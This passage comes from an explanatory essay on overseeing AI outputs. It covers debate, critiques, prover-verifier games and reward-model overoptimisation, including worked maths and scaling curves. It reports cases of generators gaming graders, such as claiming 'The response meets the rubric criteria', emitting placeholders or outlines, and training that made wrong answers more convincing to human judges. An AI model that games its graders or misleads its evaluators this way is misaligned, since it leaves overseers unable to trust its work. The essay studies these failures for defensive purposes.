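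One scheme is to ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. In the nurse's case, the first expert might write that her repayments were too high for her income. If the second could run the bank's scoring model, it could rerun the model with her income doubled, report that she was still refused, and win. The judge would learn the result of a counterfactual test without thinking of the test itself. But if neither expert could run the model, they could only argue about which reason sounded more likely.

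Christiano thought a trial would need only a few experts, a judge from outside the field, a hard question and between two and eight hours. The judge's answers could then be compared with the experts' own or with the truth. The essay also gives reasons why success with people might not carry over to AI. Human experts may follow the norms of polite discussion even when breaking them would help them, or may be bad at deception. An AI system might not be able to explain its reasoning at all. Christiano worried more that AI systems might think differently from people than that they would know much more, since experts with plenty of time already far outmatch a layperson in a hurry.

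Recent evidence suggests that hearing from one persuasive adviser, with nobody to contradict it, is not enough for people to judge well. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on science, probability and logic and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. For some people the chatbot always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for a wrong one. When people found out the right answer after each conversation, they learned to tell the difference, and the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. When they didn't find out, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the reliable one 38 per cent.

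Arguing for the truth gave a chatbot an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. The questions were chosen to be hard, with an average accuracy of 47 per cent in an earlier trial, so people may do better on subjects they know. But judges face much the same difficulty when they assess work they couldn't do themselves, and they usually don't learn afterwards whether they were right.

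### Written critiques

The simplest aid is a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write criticisms of summaries. Human judges who were given these criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws in the summaries than judges who were not. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead.

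Relying on a critic assumes that confirming a fault is easier than finding it, which is also why DeepSeek could use a second model to check the faults its proof verifier reported. A judge can confirm that a summary leaves out a main character by looking at the passage, but can't confirm a fault in an explanation of why a scoring model refused a loan unless the critic provides evidence beyond its own opinion.

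The method also depends on the critic reporting the faults it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones with their ability to describe the faults, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. So a judge can't safely infer from a lack of serious criticism that there are no serious faults.

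Critics can also invent faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and on naturally occurring errors, judges preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But some of the bugs it reported didn't exist, and these could mislead a judge who would otherwise have been right. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

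### Debate

Debate gives the judge two advisers who argue for different answers, much as in Christiano's payment scheme. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about short stories. Two copies of a language model could read the story, and each defended one of two possible answers over several rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but software checked the debaters' quotations from it and showed the judge which were genuine.

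The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Language-model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, partly by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that a model of the judge rated highest. Judges became more accurate, since the debater with the right answer could usually find better evidence in the story. This is the most encouraging answer so far to Christiano's question, because nobody rewarded the debaters for being right.

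This result depends heavily on the checked quotations, which give the judge some facts that neither debater can fake. The debaters also have something useful to contribute because the judge can't see the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

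Debate may also help least where judges share a bias. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate or the case made by one adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs, but by only about 5 among sceptics who had started out wrong. The smaller gain is still worth having, because adding votes from the same sceptics would have made the majority more reliably wrong.

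Long arguments cause a different failure. Beth Barnes, in *Debate update* (2020), described trials with human debaters, the kind of experiment Christiano had called for. A dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the honest one knew it was wrong but couldn't say where. The judge then had only a vague objection to weigh against a detailed argument. Debate depends on the honest debater finding the flaw, and the judge recognising it, before time runs out.

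### Prover-verifier games

Critiques and debate help the judge with work that is already written. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead trained a model to write work that is easier to check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. First, a small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, then trained in two roles. Both roles earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, but the helpful prover's had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong. The verifier then trained again on the new solutions, including the wrong ones it had accepted, and the cycle repeated.

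The sneaky prover serves the same purpose as Christiano's second expert. Without it, the verifier would see few wrong solutions designed to look right, and the helpful prover could learn to get the verifier's approval without writing clearly. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. In tests with a time limit, people also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although people had taken no part in the training.

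The prover that also had to satisfy the verifier gained roughly half as much accuracy as one trained only to get the right answer. But people made more mistakes when checking solutions from the prover trained only for correctness, so its extra right answers came with explanations that were harder to trust. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training against a weak checker therefore produced both a model that was easier to check and one that was better at deceiving people, and developers would have to be sure which one they were using.

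The method needs an answer key, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are correct and the provers' rewards depend on it. Research proposals don't have one as school mathematics does, and using experts' verdicts instead would bring their shared biases into the training. The method also assumes that people can check any explanation a small model can check, which the human trials support only for short arithmetic problems. In the nurse's case, the bank could build an answer key by rerunning applications with one fact changed. A verifier trained on the results could learn to reject the letter about her income, provided it saw those results along with the letter.

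## What happens to the target property as the approval score rises

An approval model can rank explanations fairly well in a test and still become useless once developers select or train heavily on its score. The three views first disagree about how much selection or training an approval model can withstand before this happens. One holds that if judges can check the work, the target property should keep improving as long as wrong outputs rarely pass. Supporters of tests expect approval to stop tracking faithfulness early. Those who would improve the judging expect the limit to depend on how good the verdicts are.

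### A worked example

Suppose an output's approval score is S = V + E, where V is the target property, such as how faithful an explanation is, and E is everything else that affects the score, including mistakes by the judges and the approval model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language-model judge's score similarly, but splits E into bias and random noise.

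Let V and E be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator writes 16 explanations, and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selection therefore raises S by 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.
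3. For each point that S rises, V rises on average by the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. This is 1/2, so V rises by only 1.25.

Half of the apparent gain is error, but the selected explanation is still much better than a random one.

Now suppose E has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with V, so the least faithful explanations tend to get the most undeserved credit.

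- covariance of V and E = −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2
- variance of S = 1 + 4 + 2 × (−1.2) = 2.6, a standard deviation of about 1.61
- rise in S = 1.77 × 1.61 ≈ 2.85
- covariance of V and S = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2
- change in V = (−0.2 / 2.6) × 2.85 ≈ −0.22

The score rises by more than before, while the selected explanation is worse than one picked at random. Sampling more explanations widens the gap.

| Explanations sampled | S, independent errors | V, independent errors | S, persuasion against substance | V, persuasion against substance |
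|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.46 | +0.73 | +1.66 | −0.13 |
| 16 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +2.85 | −0.22 |
| 64 | +3.31 | +1.66 | +3.78 | −0.29 |
| 1,000 | +4.58 | +2.29 | +5.23 | −0.40 |

A developer who saw only the scores would prefer the approval model that makes the explanations worse.

A negative correlation between E and V doesn't make V fall on its own. If E had the same correlation of −0.6 but a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 selection would still raise V by about 0.79. V falls only when the errors are both large and negatively correlated with it. In an intermediate case, the score is almost uncorrelated with V. If the correlation were only 0.012, as it was between plausibility and precision in Chen and colleagues' prediction test, best-of-16 selection would raise V by 1.77 × 0.012, or about 0.02 standard deviations.

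### Heavy-tailed errors

In these examples V changes linearly with S, so V either rises or falls throughout as S rises. Errors with a different distribution can make V rise and then fall back. Extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution but occur much more often in a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows.

Suppose V is normal as before and independent of E, but E exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². V exceeds 10 in fewer than one in 10²³ explanations, while E exceeds 10 in one in 100. Almost every explanation that scores above 10 therefore has a large error and an ordinary V. The average V is about 0.8 among explanations that score above 3, about 0.2 among those above 10 and about 0.02 among those above 100. With the independent normal errors of the first example, explanations that score above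 10 would have an average V of about 5.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the general result. If the error E is independent of the target property V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V returns to its starting level as the score threshold rises. If E is independent of V and its tail is light enough, the average V can grow without limit, provided V itself has no upper limit.

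### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller approval models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the truth.

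They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the generator had moved from where it started. For each output of the new generator, take the logarithm of its probability under the new generator divided by its probability under the old one. The average of this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the distance is its square root:

d = √KL

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-16 gives a KL of 1.84 and a distance of 1.35, and best-of-60,000 gives about 10 and 3.2. The gold score followed these curves, where R is the gain over the starting generator:

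- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gain initially grows, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. With selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those for n up to 60,000.

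Larger approval models did better. For selection, α and β changed smoothly with the approval model's size, and the gold score peaked later and higher as size increased. More labels also helped, but less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large approval models were barely better than chance. The approval model improved a larger generator less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning covered much more distance than selection for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

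The main limitation is that the "true" score was a model's output. The curves reflect an approval model's errors in predicting its labeller's judgments, but not the labeller's own errors about the target property. In the loan example, they would cover an approval model that wrongly rewards percentages, but not readers who wrongly prefer the explanation about income. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this omission and give the robot hand as an example. With human judges, the target property could therefore start falling well before these curves suggest.

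They also point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then always rise with the approval score. They favour the explanation that optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the approval model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answers.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether heavy tails could be responsible. They looked at two open reward models' scores for thousands of texts, and searched for strings of words that one of the models would give extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found nothing extreme, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. They think a link between error and quality is the more likely cause.

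That link can be hard to notice. In one example, the approval model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the model looks unbiased. But only mediocre outputs can score far above their true quality, so they fill the top of the ranking and the gain in quality disappears.

### Later revisions

Some newer methods train the generator directly on preferences, without a separate approval model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth, so it has the same limitation.

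Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The two terms limit improvement separately. A generator that stays close to its starting point can't improve much, however good the approval model is, and moving further can't make up for information missing from the labels. Once the KL divergence K exceeds log M, where M is the number of labels, further movement adds only risk. For best-of-n selection, K grows with the logarithm of n, so doubling the labels justifies sampling at most about twice as many outputs.

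The researchers tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and with approval models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest approval model, with noiseless labels, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57 per cent for M itself. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the main finding that more labels bring sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the labels by 500 but the square root of log M by only 1.4. The theory also assumes that any errors in the labels are random. If the judges shared a bias, extra labels would stop adding useful information sooner.

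### Claims of compliance and placeholders

Many developers now score outputs against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train a generator on medical and science questions. They checked the grader's marks against those of a panel of three stronger models. At each checkpoint, they counted how many of the grader's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected.

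With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions, so by the end of training most of the apparent gains were not real. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer only implied, or gave credit for addressing the right general topic.

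A better grader solved only part of the problem. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Strong models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained generator's answers, but those that graded without it preferred the untrained generator's. A rubric is an attempt to write out a vague standard, and the generator improved on the criteria it listed at the expense of those it left out.

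Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a more blatant case from October 2026 in *OPD Before RL*. They first trained their generator to imitate answers from a larger model, which was given the rubric and told to maximise the score. They then trained the generator on the rubric score itself. One science task was to derive how particles are distributed among energy levels when they have to stay a minimum distance apart. The generator's answer described the derivation as complete, factual and clearly labelled, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The answer got full marks, although the part the researchers print contains no derivation. A rival answer with actual formulas got 0.648.

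After 600 training steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the answers. The researchers had the same language model regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for mere claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. This lowered the average score over all the answers from 0.830 to 0.404.

The researchers then removed the instruction to maximise the score from the larger model's prompt, and a different trick appeared. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the generator wrote an outline telling the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications", which also got full marks. Stricter grading cut the average score in that run from 0.677 to 0.362.

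In another case, described in *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to propose research ideas. The grader compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper that had answered the same question. Some outputs contained only a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", instead of an idea. While reasoning about these outputs, the grader, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, judged that it matched the abstract, and gave the reward.

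In all these cases the score rose because of E. These cases differ from the polished but flawed proofs described earlier because any attentive reader would notice that the derivation or the idea was missing. The graders failed at checks they could easily have done.

### Limiting drift

The usual safeguard is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting generator. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

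The penalty can also fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. In the example where E exceeds x with probability 1/x², an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million outputs. A generator that produced one such output in every 1,000 would raise its average score by at least 10 points without changing the average V. But its KL divergence would be only about 0.01, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16 selection, because 999 outputs in 1,000 would be the same as before.

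Kwa and colleagues note that a score with an upper limit prevents this. An approval model that predicts the probability of acceptance has such a limit, while one trained on comparisons usually doesn't. However, when several answers reach the limit, the score no longer distinguishes them. In the run that rewarded claims of compliance, all eight answers to a question got full marks on the rubric 41.2 per cent of the time.

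### Collecting new labels

Developers can also pause training, have judges label the generator's latest outputs and retrain the approval model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that k rounds of labelling, each covering an equal part of the distance d, would increase the final gain by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. The new labels reduce errors from unfamiliar outputs, but not those from random noise.

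Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models and a larger reward model as the labeller. The approval model became harder to exploit with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new approval model on the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the generator from its original state each round was also safer, because a generator that continued from its previous version often failed to recover from early mistakes.

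New labels would have caught the missing derivation, but not the letter about the nurse's income, which new readers would accept again.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, replace the grader during a search for better AI agents. A new grader takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as proofs marked by people. The system then discards every score that depended on the old grader. In some tasks, candidates also earn credit for rejecting outputs that the old grader had accepted. This produced a reviewer of scientific papers that was equally strict with human and AI authors. The fixed examples keep the grading reliable, so the method needs a task where someone can establish the right verdict.

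### Requiring quoted evidence

For the stricter grading, Wang and colleagues told the language model to ignore claims of compliance and quote supporting text. A separate check then removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Regrading with the new instructions lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and the check lowered it to 0.404, so most of the benefit came from the instructions. The researchers could write those instructions because they had already found the trick, and they used them to regrade finished answers, not to train a generator. A generator trained against the stricter grader might find another trick.

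Quotations help more when something is missing than when a claim is false. GopherCite's false answer about Red Bull, for example, came with a genuine quotation.

Salimi and colleagues dealt with their placeholders by having several copies of a language model discuss each idea before one of them gave a verdict. They tested this on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. A single grader was right about 85 per cent of the ideas it accepted, and the group was right about all the ideas it accepted. But the group accepted only 30 per cent of the ideas it should have, which means at most 53 of the 177. That is too few to rule out an error rate of around 5 per cent among accepted ideas. The examples also came from training runs that the researchers had used to refine the grader, so they don't show how well it would work against a generator that had adapted to the final version.

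### Stopping early

If the target property rises and then falls, developers can stop training at the peak, but they can't find the peak from the approval score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, the grader's score was still rising at or near the end of training, long after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the generator did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

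Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no panel. The generator writes answers with the rubric in its context, and the researchers calculate how much less probable those answers would be from the same generator without the rubric. The gap narrows as the generator learns to meet the rubric without having it. When the gap stops narrowing, training has stopped helping. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

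The panel graded with the rubric, however, so the signal shows when the generator stops improving on the rubric, not when the answers start getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out. Stopping early also can't raise the target property's peak. Where answers become more persuasive by losing substance, as in the second worked example, it is best not to select at all.

### Measuring how far a score can be trusted

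The problem occurs in the few outputs with the highest approval scores, so developers need to plot the target property itself as selection for approval gets stronger.

For the loan explanations, the bank could take 200 refused applications and generate 1,024 explanations of each. For each application, it would pick the explanation with the highest approval score from random subsets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 explanations, and from the full set. It would then test only the chosen explanations, by changing the facts they cite and the facts they leave out and rerunning the scoring model. This requires about 205,000 approval scores, which take little compute, but only 1,200 tests. If faithfulness has a standard deviation of 1, as V does in the worked examples, the average for each subset size would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is precise enough to distinguish a gain of 1.25 from a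 loss of 0.22.

The measure of the target property must not share the approval model's errors. Researchers often use a stronger language model's scores as a substitute for a direct measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends this by arguing that a fixed bias in the stronger model would shift all its scores up or down, but couldn't make them fall while the training score rises. A fall is therefore good evidence of trouble, but a steady rise is weaker evidence of safety, because the stronger model may also increasingly overrate the outputs as they become more persuasive.

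A single average can also hide a problem. In robot experiments, *CriticHack* (2026) found that overall success could rise while one kind of failure became more common. The bank should therefore count separately how often the selected explanations cite a reason that made no difference and how often they omit one that did.

Reinforcement learning needs its own curve, measured by running the same tests at regular checkpoints, because training can produce outputs that would never appear in 1,024 samples. If faithfulness peaked at best-of-16, the bank would know its limit for that generator, approval model and kind of application. It would have to measure again after retraining either model.

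## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing to people

The generator that wrote "The response meets the rubric criteria" fooled the language model that graded it, but it would be unlikely to fool a person. Developers can catch such failures by reading a few outputs. An answer that also fools people is more dangerous because the developers who check it may believe it.

Wrong answers that convince people should also be harder to produce than ones that only score well. The generator usually gets its training score from the approval model, not from people, so a trick has to raise that score as well as convince people. A placeholder where an idea should be only raises the score, but an invented quotation might do both, because the approval model was trained on the judgments of people who missed invented quotations.

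### Two tasks and three rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges to test whether ordinary RLHF makes models misleading without anyone intending it. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a generator on predicted approval. Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive.

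They distinguish three rewards: whether the answer is correct, whether a person with limited time accepts it, and the score that guides training. These correspond to the target property, the verdict and the approval score in the loan example.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The generator had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

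The researchers tried two approval models for the reading task. The task-specific model learned from people's verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debate study, where the arguments were about the same kind of question. The general model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

No large collection of verdicts existed for the programs, so the researchers first watched how people judged them. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. For training, the researchers therefore scored a program 1 if it passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another. Passing every official test had a correlation of only 0.49 with the judges' verdicts.

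Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes to decide, and could see the passage, the question, both options and the generator's argument. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. They rated their confidence that the output was right on a five-step scale, and a rating above 50 per cent counted as acceptance.

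The judges had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. The judges could therefore check an argument against only part of the passage.

### More approval without more accuracy

Training raised approval in all three cases and barely changed correctness.

| Task and training score | Approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
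|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general approval model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific approval model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. After training with the task-specific approval model, the judges' error rate was 58.5 per cent on questions with two options, worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

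Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the higher error rate. The reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for most judges, not just a few gullible ones (71 and 76 per cent of the reading judges in the two versions, and 90 per cent of the programming judges). With only ten programming judges, though, their result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

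Judges also became more confident in their mistakes. After the model was trained, the reading judges more often said they were completely certain that a wrong argument was right. The students more often reported 75 per cent confidence, perhaps because they knew a hard program could contain a bug they had missed.

### How the wrong answers changed

One question was whether the Belphins in a science fiction story were robots or aliens. They were robots, but the generator answered "aliens" both before and after training. Before training, it cited a line in which a character insists that everybody is happy, and a judge objected that the quotation did not support the claim. After training, it quoted lines about the stars and added that the Belphins came from another solar system. A judge wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

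The untrained generator's arguments often had obvious flaws. In one case, it started by defending one option and ended up defending the other. The trained generator argued for the same side throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot. Both generators invented evidence, but the trained one's sounded more relevant.

The programs changed in a similar way. In one problem, the program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a queue for cinema tickets. The untrained generator's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and a judge saw the fault quickly. The trained generator's program was wrong too, but it had no such obvious weak point. It passed all five tests the judge wrote, and the judge accepted it.

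The trained generator's wrong programs generally had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The untrained generator's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the judge's first test. This isn't very surprising, because the training score rewarded programs for passing two easy tests. But the generator had never seen the judges' tests, so what it learned carried over to real people.

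Wen and colleagues also trained generators on correctness itself and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than before. On the reading task, training didn't reward the generator for arguing well, so its arguments were unconvincing and judges often answered that they were unsure. On the programming task, the judges' confidence better predicted whether a program worked.

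This comparison suggests that the flawed score, not reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers persuasive. It doesn't show which flaw was responsible, because the correctness reward differs from the approval models in two ways. No person's biases went into it, and it contains the right answer.

A further test used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for signs of deception in Wen and colleagues' generator. Similar probes had detected bad code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger. On this generator, the probe did little better than guessing. Methods that detect deliberately planted deception may therefore miss wrong answers that become persuasive as a side effect of training.

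### An approval model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they set out to build on this work and found a problem in the code. When they repeated the training on the reading task, the generator learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The starting version that the original team published already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

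The code had cut each story to a few hundred tokens before showing it to the generator. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The approval model received the question, the two options and the generator's argument, but no part of the story.

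Neither the generator nor the approval model had access to the source text. Training therefore couldn't make the generator right more often, and the approval model couldn't penalize invented quotations. Training could do little except make the generator's arguments more convincing.

The human judges had the story, so the criticism doesn't affect their verdicts. They accepted more of this generator's wrong answers after training. The dispute is about why this happened and whether developers who train their models normally should expect the same result.

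Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general approval model and gave both models the full story. This required a newer generator, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 couldn't handle texts that long. They also had the generator reason before answering, and rewrote the prompts to tell both models about a check that marks which quotations appear in the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

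The generator became much more accurate, which reverses one of the original findings, but this result covers only one of the three cases in the original study. There were also no human judges, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. They could have become more convincing even if training meant that readers were misled less often overall. Suppose the share of wrong answers that readers accept had risen from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as before, while accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted would still fall from 0.51 × 0.467, or 24 per cent, to 0.28 × 0.702, or 20 per cent.

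The rerun also changed several things at once. To separate them, Chandna and colleagues kept the new generator and prompts but took the full story away again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the score rises while accuracy falls, did not return. They write at one point that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern, but this result contradicts that claim, because the newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too. A generator can also become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, and only human judges could have shown whether that happened here.

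The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they write in a longer version of their critique that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

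### The reply

The original team replied that the flaws in the approval models were part of the design. They described the study as a "model organism", a case that researchers set up to study a failure under controlled conditions. They had not told the generator to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, so they still consider the deception unintended. They also defended the set-up as realistic, because many companies can't afford to train on very long texts and people with little time can't check a long document for every answer they judge.

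The last point has some merit, but a hurried judge can still look up a suspicious quotation, and a judge without the document can't. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific approval model couldn't read the whole story either, but they had software that told them which quotations were genuine, and the approval model did not.

Describing the study as a model organism also fits poorly with the paper itself. Its abstract refers to "a standard RLHF pipeline", and the paper contrasts its approach with work that used rewards "designed to be hacked". A reader who joined the later discussion made this objection and pointed out that other papers had cited the study as a natural example of misaligned behaviour. The critics' complaint that the paper never mentions the missing text is nearly right. An appendix lists the approval model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story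 from the generator's inputs, which did include part of it.

The study is therefore weak evidence about what normal training does when the generator and the approval model both have the information they need. It better supports a narrower claim that neither side disputes. If the approval model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the generator can't determine which are right, training will reward persuasion, even if nobody intended it to. This problem arises with the bank's explanations because the hired reader never sees how the scoring model works, not because of an oversight in the code.

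### When the judge sees everything

A judge may overrate solutions even when it has all the information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge read the whole question and written solution. As training went on, it gave the solutions higher and higher marks, while their accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

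This judge's only shortcoming was that it wasn't skilled enough. When it tried to solve the problems itself, it got about two thirds right, and the generator soon overtook it. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented the decline. But the judge was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have accepted the same wrong solutions.

Higher ratings can come with more misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. On one of the paper's tests, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). That test measured misleading language, not how many readers believed it.

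### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also win approval without a better argument, by telling users what they already think. Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. For example, a sycophantic chatbot that says Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia will agree with a user who says they think it is Sydney.

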